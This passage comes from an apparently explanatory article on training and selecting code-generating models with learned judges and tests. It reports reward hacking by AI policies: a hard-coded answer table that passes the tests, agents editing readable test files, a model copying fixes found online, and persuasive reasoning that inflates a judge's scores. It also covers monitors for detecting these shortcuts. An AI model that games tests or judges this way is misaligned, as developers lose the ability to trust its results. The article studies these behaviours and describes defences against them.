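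False claims reduce CodeScaler's accuracy on adversarial pairs to about 75%, so it still has weaknesses that a policy could exploit. The benchmark results suggest that the policies didn't exploit them enough to hurt correctness. But these results wouldn't show whether a policy had learned to decorate its correct programs too, a habit that could cause trouble later on harder problems.

CodeScaler does not remove the need for tests either, because its training labels came from them. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version on labels from KodCode's weaker tests and used both versions to train policies on the rStarCoder problems. The policy trained with the second version scored 11.6 on the Codeforces benchmark, compared with 16.0 for the policy trained with the original.

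Once trained, the judge can score problems without tests, but the gain was modest. Adding 20,000 such problems to DeepCoder's 24,000 raised the 8B policy's average from 38.6 to 39.6. On the same enlarged set, training with Skywork collapsed, and the policy's responses became extremely long while its rewards fell. This looks more like unstable training than exploitation of the judge, which would have raised the rewards.

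### Rewarding form only after the tests pass

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCode*, kept the tests and added a learned reward on top. Their reward model scores the reasoning that a policy writes before its code, not the code itself, but the same problem arises because persuasive reasoning can accompany a wrong program. Their total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\,R_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

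The first two terms are 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. Because of the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$, the reasoning score counts only if the program passes every test.

| Program | Reasoning score | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Fails, persuasive reasoning | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Fails, plain reasoning | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The gate helps when every program in a group fails. Under the plain sum, the policy still learns from those programs to write more persuasively. With the gate, they all get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. With or without the gate, a passing program never gets a lower reward than a failing one.

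Fan and colleagues found that the gate worked better than either the plain sum or weighting the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. Under the plain sum, the reasoning score rose almost to its maximum within 50 steps while coding performance stalled. With the gate, the score rose slowly and performance kept improving. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training on tests alone and 58.5% after training with ReCode. On one benchmark, the policy trained with ReCode wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the one trained on tests alone.

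A developer could put a code judge's score behind the same gate. Form would then affect rewards only among passing programs, though the policy's style might still drift. The developer would lose CodeScaler's main advantage, which is learning from groups where every attempt fails. The two studies used different policies and benchmarks, so their scores don't show which approach is better.

### Choosing a patch with both

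Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) also combined tests and a judge for best-of-N selection in *R2E-Gym*. Their model made 26 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one attempt was right for 64.4% of the bugs. Selecting with model-written tests and the project's existing ones found a correct patch for 43.7% of the bugs, compared with 42.8% for a trained judge. Using both the tests and the judge raised the figure to 51.0%.

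The combined method first keeps only the patches the judge scores highest. It then adds each remaining patch's judge score, between 0 and 1, to the number of new tests it passed. Two patches that pass nine tests and have judge scores of 0.6 and 0.8 get totals of 9.6 and 9.8. A patch that passes ten tests ranks above both, so at this stage the judge's score only breaks ties. Ties were common because, for most bugs, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the leading correct patch from the leading incorrect one.

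The initial filter is riskier, since a judge that gives a correct patch a low score because of its form can eliminate it before the tests are considered. The filter still raised the result here from 49.8% to 51.0%. Jain and colleagues suggest that it limited the damage from bad tests, a few of which passed wrong patches and failed right ones. Putting the judge first helps less when the tests are sound.

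They also warn that the judge relied on the coding agent's own commentary, such as a claim to have handled the edge cases, but the effect seems smaller than the warning implies. Training a judge without the commentary lowered the success rate only from 42.8% to 41.4%. Training one on the patch alone lowered it to 37.6%, but that also removed the results of commands the agent ran, which are fair evidence.

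### Programs written to pass tests

So far, tests have protected against a biased judge. But a policy can also exploit the tests, as this version of `longest_run` does:

```python
def longest_run(items):
    answers = {(): 0, (2, 2, 1): 2, (1, 2, 2): 2, (5, 5, 5): 3}
    return answers.get(tuple(items), 1)
```

It passes all five tests in the table at the start but returns 1 for `[3, 3]`. A bigger test suite would catch it, but an agent that can read the tests could add the new answers to the list.

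The Qwen Team found that one model learned during training to look up the original fix online, among other shortcuts. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, it passed the tests using a suspicious shortcut in 28.6% of attempts and without one in 40.2%. The team trained it again with a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised shortcuts. Suspicious passes fell to 0.6% and clean passes rose to 60.5%, but the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so choosing by test results alone would have favoured the worse model. The same monitor supplied the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so a pass that used a shortcut it missed would count as clean.

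In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared how well judges and hidden tests detect such gaming. They gave three coding agents from 2025 a set of 154 hard contest problems and left most of the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. They hid 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. A judge read the problem and the final code and decided whether the solution was legitimate.

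On problems with clear answers, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors as judges, and GPT-5 made one. The hidden tests added little to the judges' verdicts. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed every hidden test even though they used shortcuts that weren't fully general. Of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

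The near-perfect record is weaker evidence than it appears. The 308 solutions used to compare the judges included only 12 confirmed cases of gaming, and many of those came from problems whose tests rejected valid answers. GPT-5 missed two of the 12. Apart from spot checks, Gabor and colleagues reviewed only solutions that at least one detector had flagged, so a gamed solution that every detector missed would count as legitimate.

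Detecting a hard-coded answer is also a different task from predicting correctness. A reader can see that the table of answers above isn't a general method without tracing the code. The bug in the faulty `longest_run` from the first section is harder to spot, because it is a misplaced line in a real attempt at a general solution. A judge could catch every table of answers and still accept that program, so success on *EvilGenie* doesn't show that a judge can replace tests.

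Gaming is harder to detect in long coding sessions. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built 517 synthetic sessions, about half of which contained some kind of gaming. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it read several together. Newer models may do better, but the comparison suggests showing a judge several attempts at once to find suspicious ones.

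### Deciding what to run

The right combination depends on whether good tests exist and on how strongly the system optimises against the judge.

1. If tests exist, run them on known correct and incorrect programs, since a suite can pass bad code or reject good code. If the suite is sound, let it decide which programs are correct. In training, count the judge's score only for programs that pass.

2. If several candidates pass, use the judge to choose among them, after normalising names and comments if its audit showed that they matter. On tasks with a second, stricter test suite, compare its choices with random ones. A judge that does no better than chance adds only its preferences about form.

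3. Ask a judge separately whether each passing program looks hard-coded or tampers with the tests. Settle its suspicions by running new tests. When Rajan asked a judge whether new tests would accept the correct patch and catch a particular wrong one, it was wrong on 30 of the 61 positive verdicts that running the code could settle.

4. If running every candidate costs too much, let the judge discard the least promising ones first. Run a random sample of the discarded programs too, because the share of them that pass shows how many correct solutions the filter loses.

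5. If only a judge is available, audit it on the grid of rewritten programs before using it. Include forms that the policy already writes, and estimate each one's exposure by multiplying its frequency among wrong programs by the judge's acceptance rate for it. For best-of-N, build tests for a sample of tasks and find the list length at which the judge's picks stop improving.

6. During training, repeat the audit on the policy's latest programs. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second pattern replaced the first one exploited, and the exposures measured at the start did not predict it. Keep some tested problems out of training and compare the judge's average score with the pass rate on them. With 400 independent programs, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a small decline will take more programs to detect. If the judge's score keeps rising while the pass rate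 stalls or falls, stop the run, examine the forms that have become more common, and retrain the judge on recent programs with labels from tests.
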